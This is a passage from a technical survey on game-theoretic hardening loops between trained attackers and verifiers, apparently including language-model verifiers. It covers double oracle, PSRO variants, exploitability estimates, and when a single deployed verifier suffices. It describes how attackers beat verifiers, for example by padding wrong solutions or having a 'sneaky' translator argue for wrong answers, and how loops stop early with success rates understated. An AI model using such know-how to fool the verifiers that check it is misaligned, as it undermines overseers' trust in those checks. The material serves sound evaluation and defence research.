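Stopping after round 3 would be dangerous. The developer has two attackers and two verifiers at that point, and the verifier mixture holds both attackers to a success rate of 1/3, so the developer would see a verifier that blocks every known attack two thirds of the time. But exploit 2, which the run has not yet found, would succeed 5/6 of the time. It gets past setting 1 half the time and setting 3 always, and the mixture uses setting 3 two thirds of the time.

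The mixture favors setting 3 because it was trained against only exploits 1 and 3. Exploit 3 beats setting 1 every time, while exploit 1 beats setting 3 only half the time, so the linear program puts more weight on setting 3 until the two exploits succeed equally often. Setting 3 is vulnerable to exploit 2, but this doesn't affect the calculation because exploit 2 isn't a row yet. Choosing between the same two settings with equal probability would have limited exploit 2's success rate to 3/4, and using setting 1 two thirds of the time would have limited every exploit to 2/3 or less. The mixture that is optimal against all known attackers is therefore worse against the full game than an equal mixture of the same two settings.

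The restricted value doesn't help either. It runs 0, 1, 1/3, 2/3, 1/2, because a new exploit can only raise it and a new setting can only lower it, and at any given point it may lie on either side of the true value of 1/2. The figure that matters is u, and the developer has it only because the attacker's oracle searched outside the restricted game. (An oracle that missed exploit 2 would have ended the run in round 3.)

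When the game includes the fourth exploit, which succeeds 90% of the time against every setting, the attacker adds it in round 3 because its success rate of 0.9 beats exploit 2's 5/6. From then on the restricted value is 0.9 and the attacker plays nothing else. Any verifier mixture that uses setting 1 at most 90% of the time is then optimal in the restricted game. If the linear program returns one that uses setting 1 at least 20% of the time, exploit 2 does no better than 90%, and the run ends in round 4 without ever training exploit 2 or setting 2. If it returns setting 3 alone, exploit 2 succeeds every time and the run needs another round. Both are correct solutions of the restricted game, and how the solver chooses between them matters for the theory.

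### Trained networks as oracles

A hardening loop has no shortest-path algorithm to find the best attack on a mixture of verifiers. Lanctot and colleagues, at DeepMind, replaced both oracles with reinforcement learning and called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. (A policy is a trained network's complete way of acting, the equivalent of a strategy in this game.) PSRO starts from a policy that acts at random. In each round, each side trains a new network against opponents drawn for every game from the current mixture of the other side's saved networks. Because the opponents are fixed during training, this is ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning, and any method for that can be used.

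The new networks then play all the saved ones to fill in the missing entries of the payoff table, also called the cross-play matrix. If each of the two players has K saved networks, the table has K² entries, each estimated from simulated games. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, played up to 3,000 games per pair. At that rate, 50 saved attackers and 50 saved verifiers would need 7.5 million games, and an attack success rate would still have a standard error of almost one percentage point. Scoring takes less compute when the verifier judges one message at a time, because the developer can reuse each attacker's stored outputs with every verifier.

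The last component is the meta-strategy solver, the rule that turns the payoff table into probabilities for the next round of training. Lanctot and colleagues show that the loops in the earlier sections are all PSRO with different solvers. The table shows the results of four solvers for the position in round 3 of the trace, where the saved verifiers are setting 1 and then setting 3. The solver in the last row came later.

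| Solver | Weight on settings 1 and 3 | Resulting loop | Best attack on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on the newest opponent | 0, 1 | Alternating best response | 1 |
| Equal weights | 1/2, 1/2 | Fictitious play | 3/4 |
| Equilibrium of the restricted game | 1/3, 2/3 | Double oracle | 5/6 |
| Least exploitable mixture | 2/3, 1/3 | Anytime double oracle | 2/3 |

If the solver instead puts all the weight on the opponent that is still being trained, the result is independent learning, where both sides update at once, as in gradient descent-ascent. (In PSRO both sides normally train at the same time, whereas the verifier in a hardening loop usually waits for the new attacker. That changes the order of a cycle but doesn't stop it.)

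Lanctot and colleagues first tested independent learning by training pairs of agents to play laser tag in several separate runs, then pairing agents from different runs. The runs differed only in their random seed, but the average total score fell by 34.2% on the smallest map and 71.7% on the largest, because each agent had adapted to its own partner. For agents trained against mixtures over ten levels of saved opponents, the drops were 5.5% and 15.0%. Laser tag isn't zero-sum as they scored it, so these results are weak evidence about exploitability, but a verifier that trains alongside a single attacker could overfit to it in the same way.

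They also argue against the pure double oracle solver, because a response to the restricted equilibrium gets no practice in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. Their solvers give every saved strategy a probability of at least γ/(K+1), where γ sets how much of the mixture goes to exploration. In Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability.

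Even so, PSRO levelled off there at a higher exploitability than neural fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious play that uses neural networks. PSRO did converge faster at the start, and it did better against fixed, weaker opponents. The proposed explanation for its higher exploitability is that PSRO picks one complete policy at the start of each game, while fictitious self-play learns an average that can mix differently at every decision, including those late in a hand. A verifier that returns one verdict per case has no later decisions, so this disadvantage may not carry over.

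### How many rounds it can take

Neither the finite-game proof nor the robot experiments give a useful general bound on the number of rounds, and Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that none exists. They measure a game's size by its number of states. A game with about k states can have 2ᵏ strategies, because a strategy can be a string of k binary choices.

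In the simplest of these games, one player writes down a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it. The only equilibrium uses every string, so double oracle has to find all 2^k of them to reach it, whatever the tie-breaking rule. But this failure is mild, because after 2t rounds neither player can gain more than 1/t by deviating, where payoffs range from −1 to 1. Twenty rounds limit the gain to 0.1, which is enough for most purposes.

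Their second game is much worse. Each player picks a number below n. The larger number scores 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one, and the loser loses the same amount. Both players should always pick the highest number. Suppose the highest number either side has found so far is M. Against any mixture of numbers up to M, a number above M + 1 always scores 1, while M + 1 scores 2 against M and 1 against anything lower. So the best response is never more than M + 1, and the highest number found goes up by at most one per round. If players enter the number bit by bit, without seeing each other's bits, the game has about k states and n = 2ᵏ. From a random start, the expected number of rounds is proportional to 2ᵏ, and the gap stays large until the end. At k = 30 that is on the order of a billion rounds.

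The run is long only because the players use best responses. An attacker that gave up one point against the current opponent and picked the highest number would end the run immediately. A hardening loop could be drawn out for a similar reason if the easiest way to beat each new verifier is to go one step past its latest defence, say by padding a wrong solution slightly more than the verifier has learned to penalize.

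A restricted game can have several equilibria and a mixture can have several best responses, and the algorithm doesn't specify which to use. For narrower classes of game, Zhang and Sandholm's results assume increasingly unfavorable choices among these.

| Zero-sum game | Starting strategies | Choice among equilibria | Choice among best responses | Gap that persists for exponentially many rounds |
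|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | Any | Any | Any | None of practical size |
| Larger number, with the bonus | Random | Only one exists | Only one exists | Constant |
| Larger number, without the bonus | Random | Only one exists | Worst possible | Constant |
| One of k one-move contests, drawn at random | Worst possible | Worst possible | Worst possible | 2/k |

In the third game, every higher number is equally good against the current one, so a random choice would skip ahead, and the proof works only if the opponent always chooses the smallest step. The last game, unlike the others, has positions that form a tree, as in poker, and its proof depends on adding responses that don't improve the player's result. A loop that adds a response only if it gains at least some fixed amount avoids the slowdown in this example, but not in the first three. The paper leaves open whether the loop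 can still be exponentially slow on tree-shaped games under a fair tie-breaking rule.

These are worst cases, and Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice double oracle tends to converge within tens or hundreds of rounds, even on games too large to enumerate. Their examples are StarCraft and Barrage Stratego, both with trained networks as oracles. Nobody has a theorem that identifies which games converge this fast, and it's hard to say whether a game between an attacker and a language-model verifier would.

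### When stopping early makes things worse

No developer will run a hardening loop until neither oracle can find a better response, so the mixture has to be good when the budget runs out. Double oracle has no guarantee of this. McAleer and colleagues give an example in which both players choose from the same three strategies. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by one point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by two points, and every other pairing is a draw. If both players start with strategy 1, exploitability, the sum of what the two could gain by deviating, is 2. Both then add strategy 2 and play only that, because it beats strategy 1 in the restricted game, and exploitability rises to 4. In a version with nine strategies, exploitability rose in every round except the last.

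Their remedy, anytime double oracle, changes what each side optimizes. The verifier mixes its saved settings to get the best worst-case result against every exploit in the full game. The attacker mixes its saved exploits in the same way against all settings. In the example, each player uses strategy 1 two thirds of the time and strategy 2 one third, and the sum falls from 2 to 4/3. The sum can never rise, because each player can still use its old mixture after its set of saved strategies grows. On the three-exploit game, the success rate of the best attack on the verifier over five rounds is 1, 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, compared with 1, 1, 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2 for double oracle.

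The loop can stop too early if the oracle returns a strategy that is already saved, a problem that McAleer and colleagues mention. In the same game, after round 1 the attacker has exploits 1 and 3, and its safest mixture uses exploit 1 two thirds of the time. Settings 1 and 3 are both best responses to that mixture. If the oracle returns setting 1, which the verifier already has, the loop stops with a verifier that exploit 3 beats every time. The algorithm therefore has to require a best response that it hasn't saved yet. That is hard to enforce in a training run, although McAleer and colleagues suggest rewarding networks for being different. A developer who checks the duality gap would at least notice the problem, because the gap is still 2/3.

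Finding the least exploitable mixture exactly requires solving a game in which one side can use any strategy, which is almost as hard as the original problem. The practical version, anytime PSRO, approximates the mixture by online learning. Throughout each round, it alternates between training one attacker network against the verifier mixture and using a low-regret method to shift the mixture toward the saved verifiers that do best against this attacker. The theorem that exploitability never increases assumes exact responses, so it doesn't cover this version.

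In McAleer and colleagues' experiments, anytime PSRO mostly behaved as intended. In a game with continuous moves that suits PSRO badly, ordinary PSRO took about 5 million games to become less exploitable than its random starting point, while the anytime version rarely got worse and was less exploitable throughout. On Leduc poker with neural networks, the two did about equally well, but the anytime version improved more smoothly.

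*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou et al., 2022) targets the same mixture with less simulation. The method learns the mixture against an opponent that is being trained anyway, so much of the payoff table between saved strategies is unnecessary.

### Saving mixtures as well as single strategies

Even a perfect choice of probabilities can't make up for missing strategies. If the equilibrium mixes equally over a thousand strategies, a loop that adds them one at a time needs to add all thousand. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a ring of six strategies, each of which beats one neighbour and loses to the other. Its method addresses the problem by saving a mixed strategy in every round, alongside the usual best response.

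During the round, they train one more network against the opponent's best response, while that best response trains against a mixture that already includes the new network. The two adapt to each other as in ordinary self-play. At the end they save the average of all versions of the new network, either by keeping checkpoints and drawing one at random or by training a network to imitate them. In the three-exploit game, a verifier that happened to save the equal mixture this way would finish in one step. The method needs no more games than anytime PSRO, since the extra network learns from the same games, but it takes more computation. In the paper's experiments it was far less exploitable than PSRO and anytime PSRO on Leduc poker from the first round on, and on many games it converged in a few rounds.

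The extra network may also help with the number game. The two networks can respond to each other's improvements within a single round, so the highest number could climb many steps in that round. The networks still have to be trained through those steps, but the restricted game stays small.

### Choosing what to add

Every solver in the table of loops except the last uses only the restricted game's payoffs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for every such solver and every N, some game with N strategies per player makes PSRO either fail to converge or add all N strategies before converging. In many of these games, a solver with knowledge of the full game would finish in a few rounds. Developers don't have that knowledge, but they can estimate a small part of it.

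Global PSRO estimates population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of a set of saved strategies. In each round, it trains several candidate responses, one to the mixture from an ordinary solver and the others to random mixtures. It then estimates what the population exploitability would be with each candidate added, using the same online procedure as anytime PSRO, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also adds the best response found during that candidate's estimation, so the population grows by two strategies per round. To reduce computation, it uses one network for all the candidates, with the mixture to respond to as an extra input.

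The comparison used 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, and gave each method 153.6 million steps of play. The figures are estimates of population exploitability over four runs.

| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO with the restricted equilibrium | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.369 | 0.230 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Best of the 13 other methods at the end | 0.212 | 0.132 |
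| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.046 |

Anytime PSRO was well ahead of ordinary PSRO early on but no better at the end, which fits a method designed to be stopped early. The runner-up, in the fourth row, is NeuPL, which keeps the whole population in one network, here with the AlphaRank solver. Global PSRO beat every version of NeuPL, so sharing a network can't fully explain Global PSRO's lead. Removing the selection step, by choosing a candidate at random or training only one, hurt performance most. On Kuhn poker, a tiny game, the restricted equilibrium was slightly better.

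The estimates rely on trained attackers, so they may be too low. Zhang and colleagues' method also makes only slow progress in the number game. Every candidate is a best response to some mixture of saved numbers, so it is at most one above the highest saved number. With two additions per round, the highest number rises by at most two. A developer who suspects that a loop is progressing this slowly would need attackers that train on something other than the saved verifiers.

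### Sharing the cost of training

In standard PSRO, each side generates its own training games, although both sets come from much the same players. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) record one set of games between the current mixtures and train both responses on it, which halves the number of games when there are two players.

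However, the record contains only the moves that the current mixtures make. A best response often depends on moves that neither mixture uses, and a method that learns from a fixed record can't try them. On Kuhn poker, where the record covers everything, the shared version stayed close to PSRO. On Leduc poker, it stalled at a higher exploitability.

It worked best to let each player depart from its mixture with probability δ at every move and play its half-trained response instead. With δ = 0.5, the shared version came near PSRO's accuracy on Leduc poker after 100 rounds with half the training games. It matched PSRO when every tenth round used separate training, which took a few more games. Departing to play random moves was much less effective, and with δ above 0.4 it was worse than not departing at all.

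The paper also proves that if each side finds a response within ε of the best one against the altered mixtures, the final mixtures are an equilibrium to within ε + 2Rδ, where R is the range of possible payoffs. For the best setting, δ = 0.5, the second term equals R. No player can gain more than R by changing strategy, so at that setting the theorem holds for any pair of strategies, and the evidence for the method comes from its experiments. The bound is informative for small δ. At δ = 0.1, which worked best with random departures, the second term is a fifth of R.

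## Approximate best responses and the exploits they miss

Double oracle ends at an equilibrium if both oracles return exact best responses, which training can't guarantee. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Online Double Oracle* that if every response is within ε of the best one, the loop ends at a pair of mixtures from which neither side can gain more than ε by changing its own. They take this to justify using reinforcement learning as the oracle, but in a hardening loop nobody knows how large ε is.

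### The epsilon lemma

As before, the restricted game has attacker mixture x, verifier mixture y, and value w. In the full game, the best exploit succeeds against y at rate u, and the best setting lets x through at rate ℓ. Suppose the attacker's oracle returns an exploit that succeeds against y at a rate of at least u − ε₁, and the verifier's oracle returns a setting that lets x through at a rate of at most ℓ + ε₂.

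The game is finite, so eventually both oracles return strategies that are already in the restricted game, and the loop stops. The mixture y holds every saved exploit to w or less, so u − ε₁ ≤ w. The mixture x succeeds at a rate of at least w against every saved setting, so ℓ + ε₂ ≥ w. The value v of the full game lies between ℓ and u, which gives

w − ε₂ ≤ ℓ ≤ v ≤ u ≤ w + ε₁.

If both errors are at most ε, neither side can gain more than ε, and the duality gap is at most 2ε.

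The proof uses the oracles' accuracy only in the last round, so a poor response earlier does no harm as long as the loop continues. In the three-exploit game, exploit 3 always beats setting 1, and exploit 2 beats it half the time. Suppose the attacker's first training run misses exploit 3 and returns exploit 2. The next run finds exploit 3, and the loop reaches the equilibrium in round 4, one round sooner than with exact oracles.

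The two errors also affect the developer differently. Attacks can succeed at a rate of at most w + ε₁, however bad the verifier's oracle is. A weak oracle for the verifier therefore produces a worse verifier than the game allows, but the developer's estimate of how often attacks succeed against it is still right. A weak oracle for the attacker makes that estimate too low.

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) uses the safer arrangement. The defenders all follow one fixed rule, and a network trained by reinforcement learning decides which part of the map each defender can see. The attackers choose from a fixed list of hand-written rules, so their oracle can check every option. On a street map with 200 locations, the expected number of flags captured fell from 2 to 0. Apart from simulation error, that figure holds against every attack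 on the list, even if a better defence exists. In a hardening loop, the attacker is trained, so its oracle can miss exploits.

### Stopping too early

The error ε₁ is the difference between u and the success rate of the exploit that training found. Calculating ε₁ requires knowing u, which would make the lemma unnecessary. In their poker experiments, Dinh and colleagues imitated approximate oracles by adding random noise to the exact best response, which they could compute only because the games are small.

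A loop that stops because neither side's training finds an improvement has reached the "resource-bounded" equilibrium mentioned earlier. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that this is an equilibrium to within ε if both sides have the resources to find a response within ε of the best. The lemma has the same condition, and the developer can't learn from training whether it holds.

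The three-exploit game shows how large the error can be. In round 3 of the double oracle run, the verifier's mixture limits exploits 1 and 3 to a 1/3 success rate, but exploit 2 would succeed 5/6 of the time. If the attacker's training run misses exploit 2, the best it can return is one of the two exploits it already has. The verifier's oracle is exact, but it also finds no improvement, because settings 1 and 3 each let through 1/3 of the attacker's current mixture and setting 2 would let through 5/6.

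Both oracles have now returned strategies that were already saved, so the loop stops and reports a success rate of 1/3 and a duality gap of zero. The true figures are 5/6 and 1/2. The lemma still holds, with ε₁ = 1/2, but the developer cannot learn ε₁ from the run. The reported rate is even below the value of the game, 1/2, which is the lowest success rate any verifier can guarantee.

Some stopping rules would end the loop too early even with exact oracles. Frost and colleagues note that double oracle programs commonly stop when the value of the restricted game barely changes between rounds. In Zhang and Sandholm's number game, if both players start from the same number, the restricted value is 0 in every round, so this rule would stop the loop in the second round even though each player could still gain two points by going one number higher.

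### Approximate exploitability

In practice, researchers replace u with the success rate of the best attacker they manage to train. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method, which freezes the player to be tested and trains a new opponent against it. The opponent learns as AlphaZero did, with a neural network that suggests moves and a tree search that looks ahead. In card games, the search samples the hidden cards from the exact probabilities implied by the frozen player's strategy. The approximate exploitability is how much the trained opponent wins.

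This figure is a lower bound, because the trained opponent is only one of the strategies that the exact calculation considers. If training produces exploit k against a verifier mixture y, then

(Ay)ₖ ≤ maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ.

The inequality doesn't limit how far the result can fall below the true figure. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where Timbers and colleagues knew the true figure, the trained opponents reached between 86% and 99.6% of it. The next table covers three crude strategies in two-player Texas hold'em and includes local best response, an older method that combines a shallow search with a hand-written poker rule.

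| Player under test | Exact exploitability (big blinds per game) | Share found by trained opponent | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The trained opponent missed almost a third of what it could have won from a player that always calls. Local best response did well there because its built-in rule assumes that the opponent always calls, but it did poorly against random play. Since both results are lower bounds, the higher one is always the better estimate. A developer can likewise run several unrelated attack methods against a verifier and keep the highest success rate.

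A strong general opponent is a poor substitute for one trained against a particular player. In Leduc poker, a program very close to equilibrium won only 30% as much from a weak player as an exact best response would have.

In chess, Timbers and colleagues attacked their own version of AlphaZero at several stages of its training. The attacker learned to beat the version from 50,000 training steps but not those from 100,000 or more. They think the attacker never won a game early on and so had nothing to learn from. The later versions were still beatable, since even the finished agent couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above difficulty level 5. The attacker's failure was therefore weak evidence that the agent was safe.

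The Go attacker found a way to win however much search the defending agent used, though it needed longer training when the agent searched more. It exploited the way computer Go scores the final position, in which stones that human players would remove as dead stay on the board. The agent predicted a win almost until the end and then lost when the position was scored.

Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn to beat a player. Exact exploitability is the same for a chess player that loses to one clever line of play and one that always resigns, but the second is much easier to learn to beat. For a verifier, a developer could plot the attack success rate against the amount of training the attacker gets. These tests take a lot of compute. In 2020, the large games took 64 of Google's AI chips to generate play and 4 to learn from it, for a day.

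### Errors in the payoff table

Even for saved strategies, the developer has only estimates of the success rates. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) bounds the resulting error. With n independent attempts for each of N entries, the probability that every estimate is within η of the truth is at least

(1 − 2e^(−2η²n))ᴺ.

If every entry in the estimated payoff table is within η of its true value, an equilibrium of the estimated table is an equilibrium of the true one to within 2η, because a player's current payoff and its payoff after switching can each be off by η. For 50 attackers and 50 verifiers, 2,300 attempts per entry are enough for η = 0.05 with 95% confidence. The 3,000 per pair that McAleer and colleagues used would give η of about 0.044. This bound is much looser than the standard error of a single entry because it covers all 2,500 entries at once.

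Developers often look at early results and then run more attempts on the entries that seem to matter, which invalidates a bound that assumes a fixed sample size. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) uses a bound that holds for all sample counts simultaneously, so it remains valid under this kind of sampling. The paper also fills in untested entries with the largest possible payoff when it bounds what a player could gain by deviating. Here, that means assuming an attack always succeeds against a verifier it hasn't been tested on. If that verifier has a 2% weight in the mixture, the assumption adds at most two percentage points to the attack's estimated success rate. Developers can therefore skip many of the pairs that involve rarely used verifiers.

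In experiments, *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) found that the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, and that fewer strategy pairs were mistaken for equilibria as the samples increased. But sampling can't reveal a missing strategy. After round 3 of the three-exploit game, a million more attempts would only confirm that exploits 1 and 3 each succeed a third of the time.

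Training both sides on one shared set of recorded games adds another error, for which Bighashdel and colleagues gave the bound ε + 2Rδ. Their proof uses δ, the probability that a player departs from its mixture at a given move, as the probability of departing anywhere in the game. The probability of departing at least once in H moves is 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ.

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, the opponent makes 20 moves, and δ = 0.1. The opponent then departs at least once in 88% of the recorded games. A response that earns 1 if the opponent ever departs, and 0 otherwise, averages 0.88 in the recorded games but earns nothing against the real mixture. The oracle would select it over a response that always earns 0.8. The loop could then stop with 0.8 still to gain, although the stated bound allows only 0.2. Replacing δ with 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ, where H is the number of moves the opponent makes, corrects the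 bound. If the verifier gives one verdict per case and the attacker is learning, H is 1 and the two bounds are the same.

### Retraining against an unchanged opponent

If training runs vary in quality, the measured success rate will change between rounds even if the verifier stays the same. Bagunu (2026) measured this variation directly in *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*. In quantum key distribution, two parties build a shared secret key from quantum signals. An eavesdropper who measures the signals disturbs them, which raises the error rate the parties see. They normally abort when that rate reaches about 11%. Bagunu's attacker learned when to intercept, and the detector learned where to set the abort threshold within a range of 8% to 12%.

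The two sides alternated for 20 rounds, with a new attacker trained from scratch in each. Bagunu measured how often the detector caught that attacker. As a control, Bagunu froze the final detector and trained five new attackers against it, changing only the random seed. The table compares the standard deviation of the detection rate over the last ten rounds with that across the five retrained attackers, both in percentage points. The rows differ in the attacker's learning rule and in the channel's error rate without an eavesdropper.

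| Learning rule | Channel error rate | Swing between rounds | Spread on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1% | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Q-learning | 3% | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| SARSA | 3% | 17.5 | 8.3 |
| Double Q-learning | 1% | 30.9 | 23.6 |
| Double Q-learning | 3% | 27.0 | 35.5 |

The swings didn't shrink between the first ten rounds and the last ten, so Bagunu concludes that the game doesn't settle. He also concludes that retraining alone would produce swings of about this size, and that no single round is enough to certify a learned detector. A matching control for the detector gave a similar result. Between rounds, the detector changed 18% to 39% of its relevant decisions, while detectors retrained against one frozen attacker disagreed with each other on 19% to 60%.

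SARSA is the exception, with a swing about twice the standard deviation. But a standard deviation estimated from five runs is very imprecise. If the rates are roughly normal, the true value could be anywhere from 5 to 24 points, so the exception may be due to chance.

The control makes it harder to tell whether the game converged, because a settled game would show similar swings if the attackers were this erratic. The best evidence of something besides noise comes from the 3% channel, where the correlation between one round's detection rate and the next averaged between −0.27 and −0.33. Independent noise would give about −0.05, and the standard error was about 0.10. Good rounds for the detector tended to come just before bad ones, as they would in a cycle. At 1% there was no clear pattern.

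A better control would train several attackers against the detector from every round and compare the round averages. Bagunu used only the final detector, which may not be typical. With Q-learning at 1%, for example, the spread across attackers retrained against that detector was more than twice the swing between rounds, which would be very unlikely if every detector produced the same amount of noise.

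The same row also gives information about ε. The five attackers had an average detection rate of 22.9% with a standard deviation of 38.6 points, so the detector must have caught at least one of them at least 75% of the time and the other four less than 10% of the time on average. A developer who had trained only the attacker it caught most often would have thought the detector was good. Retraining therefore shows that one run can be at least 65 points worse than another at avoiding detection. It can't show how far the best of the five is from a true best response, because all five may have missed the same exploit.

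### Choices that affect the attacker's quality

Four choices largely determine how good the attacker's oracle is. Most mistakes in them make the verifier look safer than it is, but a few make it look less safe.

Giving attackers too little compute makes their measured success rate too low, and the error can grow as the verifier improves. If exploits take longer to find against later verifiers, as they did against Go agents that searched more, attackers with a fixed budget will succeed less often even if the verifiers are just as exploitable. The success rate then falls from round to round, just as it would if the loop were working. The epsilon lemma depends only on the last round, so a developer should save much of the budget for a final attack. In games where they couldn't compute exact best responses, Bighashdel and colleagues gave each final test attacker 100,000 games, compared with 50,000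 for each response during training.

Fine-tuning the previous round's attacker takes less compute than training from scratch and starts from something that recently worked, but the attacker may only find variations on the exploit it already knows. If every small change to exploit 3 lowers its success rate, fine-tuning will never reach exploit 2. Training from scratch avoids this, but the attacker can fail to get a first success to learn from, as the chess attacker did. Timbers and colleagues suggest starting from a network that has learned to predict the results of games the tested agents play against each other. A developer could also try both starting points and keep the better attacker. Fine-tuned attackers accumulate training over the rounds, so a rising success rate may reflect the extra training rather than a weaker verifier.

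Training attackers from several seeds reduces the chance of missing an exploit. If each run independently has a 30% chance of finding exploit 2, five runs will all miss it 17% of the time and ten runs 3% of the time. The developer should report the best run, since the average over seeds describes a typical attacker rather than the strongest one found. But the best of several noisy test results tends to be too high. If five attackers each have a true success rate of 33% and the developer tests each one 100 times, the best result will average about 39%. Testing the chosen attacker again on new cases removes this bias.

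The estimate of exploitability can be too low or too high, depending on how much access the attacker has to the verifier. An attacker that sees only whether the verifier accepted its output learns little when almost every attempt fails, and a numerical score would give it more to learn from. Testing with less access than real attackers will have makes the verifier look too safe. Too much access can make the estimate higher than the true exploitability, so it is no longer a lower bound. In the three-exploit game, an attacker that knows the verifier chooses among its settings with equal probability succeeds half the time, but one that also sees which setting the verifier has drawn succeeds every time. Timbers and colleagues avoided this mistake in poker by hiding the opponent's actual cards from the search.

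## Replacing a mixture of verifiers with one deployed network

Even if every attacker in a hardening run is a true best response, the run produces a mixture of verifiers, and developers usually want to deploy one network. In the three-exploit game, deploying one network instead of the mixture raises the best attack's success rate from 0.5 to 1. In other games it doesn't raise the rate, and several methods keep at least part of the mixture's benefit.

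### Who moves first

A deployed network has fixed weights, so attackers can probe it as long as they like before choosing an exploit. In effect, the verifier moves first. In the three-exploit game, the attacker's success rate against a fixed setting is 1 if the verifier moves first and 0 if it moves second. Against the equal mixture, the rate is 0.5 in either order, as long as the draws stay hidden from the attacker.

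Success rates measured right after a patch reflect the order of play that is easier for the verifier, since it has just responded to the attack. Once the developer deploys the same network, it moves first and attackers can respond to it.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one side commits to a strategy and the other plays a best response to it. In prover-verifier games, the order of moves affects whether the verifier learns anything from the prover. Anil and colleagues went through the eight possible orders, which differ in who chooses weights first and in when the players learn which problem they face.

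| Order | Number of orders | What can go wrong at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier chooses first, without knowing the problem | 2 | Nothing |
| Both choose at once, then learn the problem | 1 | The verifier ignores every message |
| The prover chooses, then the verifier, then both learn the problem | 1 | The prover's messages carry no information |
| The verifier learns the problem before it chooses | 4 | The verifier outputs the known answer without checking anything |

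If the prover chooses first, any message that helps the verifier tell true claims from false ones will lead it to reject the false ones, so the prover's best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer. If the verifier chooses first, it can commit to a complete and sound way of checking, and the prover's best response is to send valid proofs whenever the answer is "yes". Any other commitment is worse for the verifier, so every equilibrium in which the verifier chooses first is complete and sound.

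The proof assumes that the verifier can learn a complete and sound protocol, which in a payoff matrix would be a column of zeros. No exploit beats such a verifier, so it loses nothing by moving first, and a mixture couldn't improve on it. The three-exploit game has no such column, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem for a game in which one fixed model solves the problem and a second model, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer when it plays the faithful role, and argues for a wrong answer when it plays the sneaky role. When the verifier moves first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the faithful translator keeps the answer and the verifier accepts that translator's correct solutions and rejects all wrong ones.

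A perfect classifier makes no errors, and the verifier could choose it, so the verifier's loss at any equilibrium must be zero. The verifier therefore accepts the faithful translator's correct solutions. If it gave some wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky translator would switch to that solution. An unfaithful translator could also get a higher reward by keeping the solver's answer, because any output that fits the role is rewarded more than any that doesn't. But the proof again requires a perfect verifier among the available ones, which is doubtful when a model with 1.5 billion weights checks the work of one with 7 billion.

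Their training loop also follows a different order from the theorem's. In each round the translator trains first, and the verifier then trains on outputs from every round so far, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before. The verifier therefore responds to past attacks without anticipating the next one. In the three-exploit game, the newest exploit would make up more than half of a pool weighted this way. If the attacker trained only against the newest verifier, the loop would cycle through the settings in the same order as alternating best response.

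### When a single verifier is enough

In a pure equilibrium, each side plays a single strategy. If a game has one, a developer can deploy a single network and lose nothing compared with a mixture. Papers on classifiers under attack reach different conclusions about whether pure equilibria exist, but they study games that differ in what each side may do. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that its game never has one. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves that its game does. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) finds that a mixture is sometimes necessary.

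| Work | What the verifier can choose | Does the attacker pay for changing an input? | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Any continuous classifier, two classes | Yes | Never |
| Pydi and Jog | Any classifier, two classes | No | Yes |
| Balcan and colleagues | A linear classifier | No | Yes |
| Pal and Vidal | One shift, added to every input of a fixed classifier | No | Yes |
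| Meunier and colleagues | Any given set of classifiers | No | Not always |

An example from Meunier and colleagues can explain most of the disagreement. Half of the inputs have label −1 and lie at 0 on a line. The rest have label +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move any input by at most 1. One of the verifier's two classifiers answers +1 only to the left of −½, and the other answers +1 only to the right of ½. Each is wrong on a quarter of the inputs without an attack and on all of them under attack.

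If the verifier picks one of the two classifiers at random, the attacker has to guess which way to move the inputs at 0, and it guesses right half the time. It can still move all the +1 inputs to 0, where both classifiers output −1. The mixture's error rate is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ = ¾, which is lower than that of either classifier alone.

The mixture helps in Meunier and colleagues' example only because the verifier's choices are limited. They exclude the classifier that always answers −1, which is wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker does. Once the verifier can choose any classifier, the game has a pure equilibrium in which the verifier always answers −1 and the attacker moves every +1 input to 0. The two labels are then equally common at 0, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. This pure equilibrium agrees with Pydi and Jog's result.

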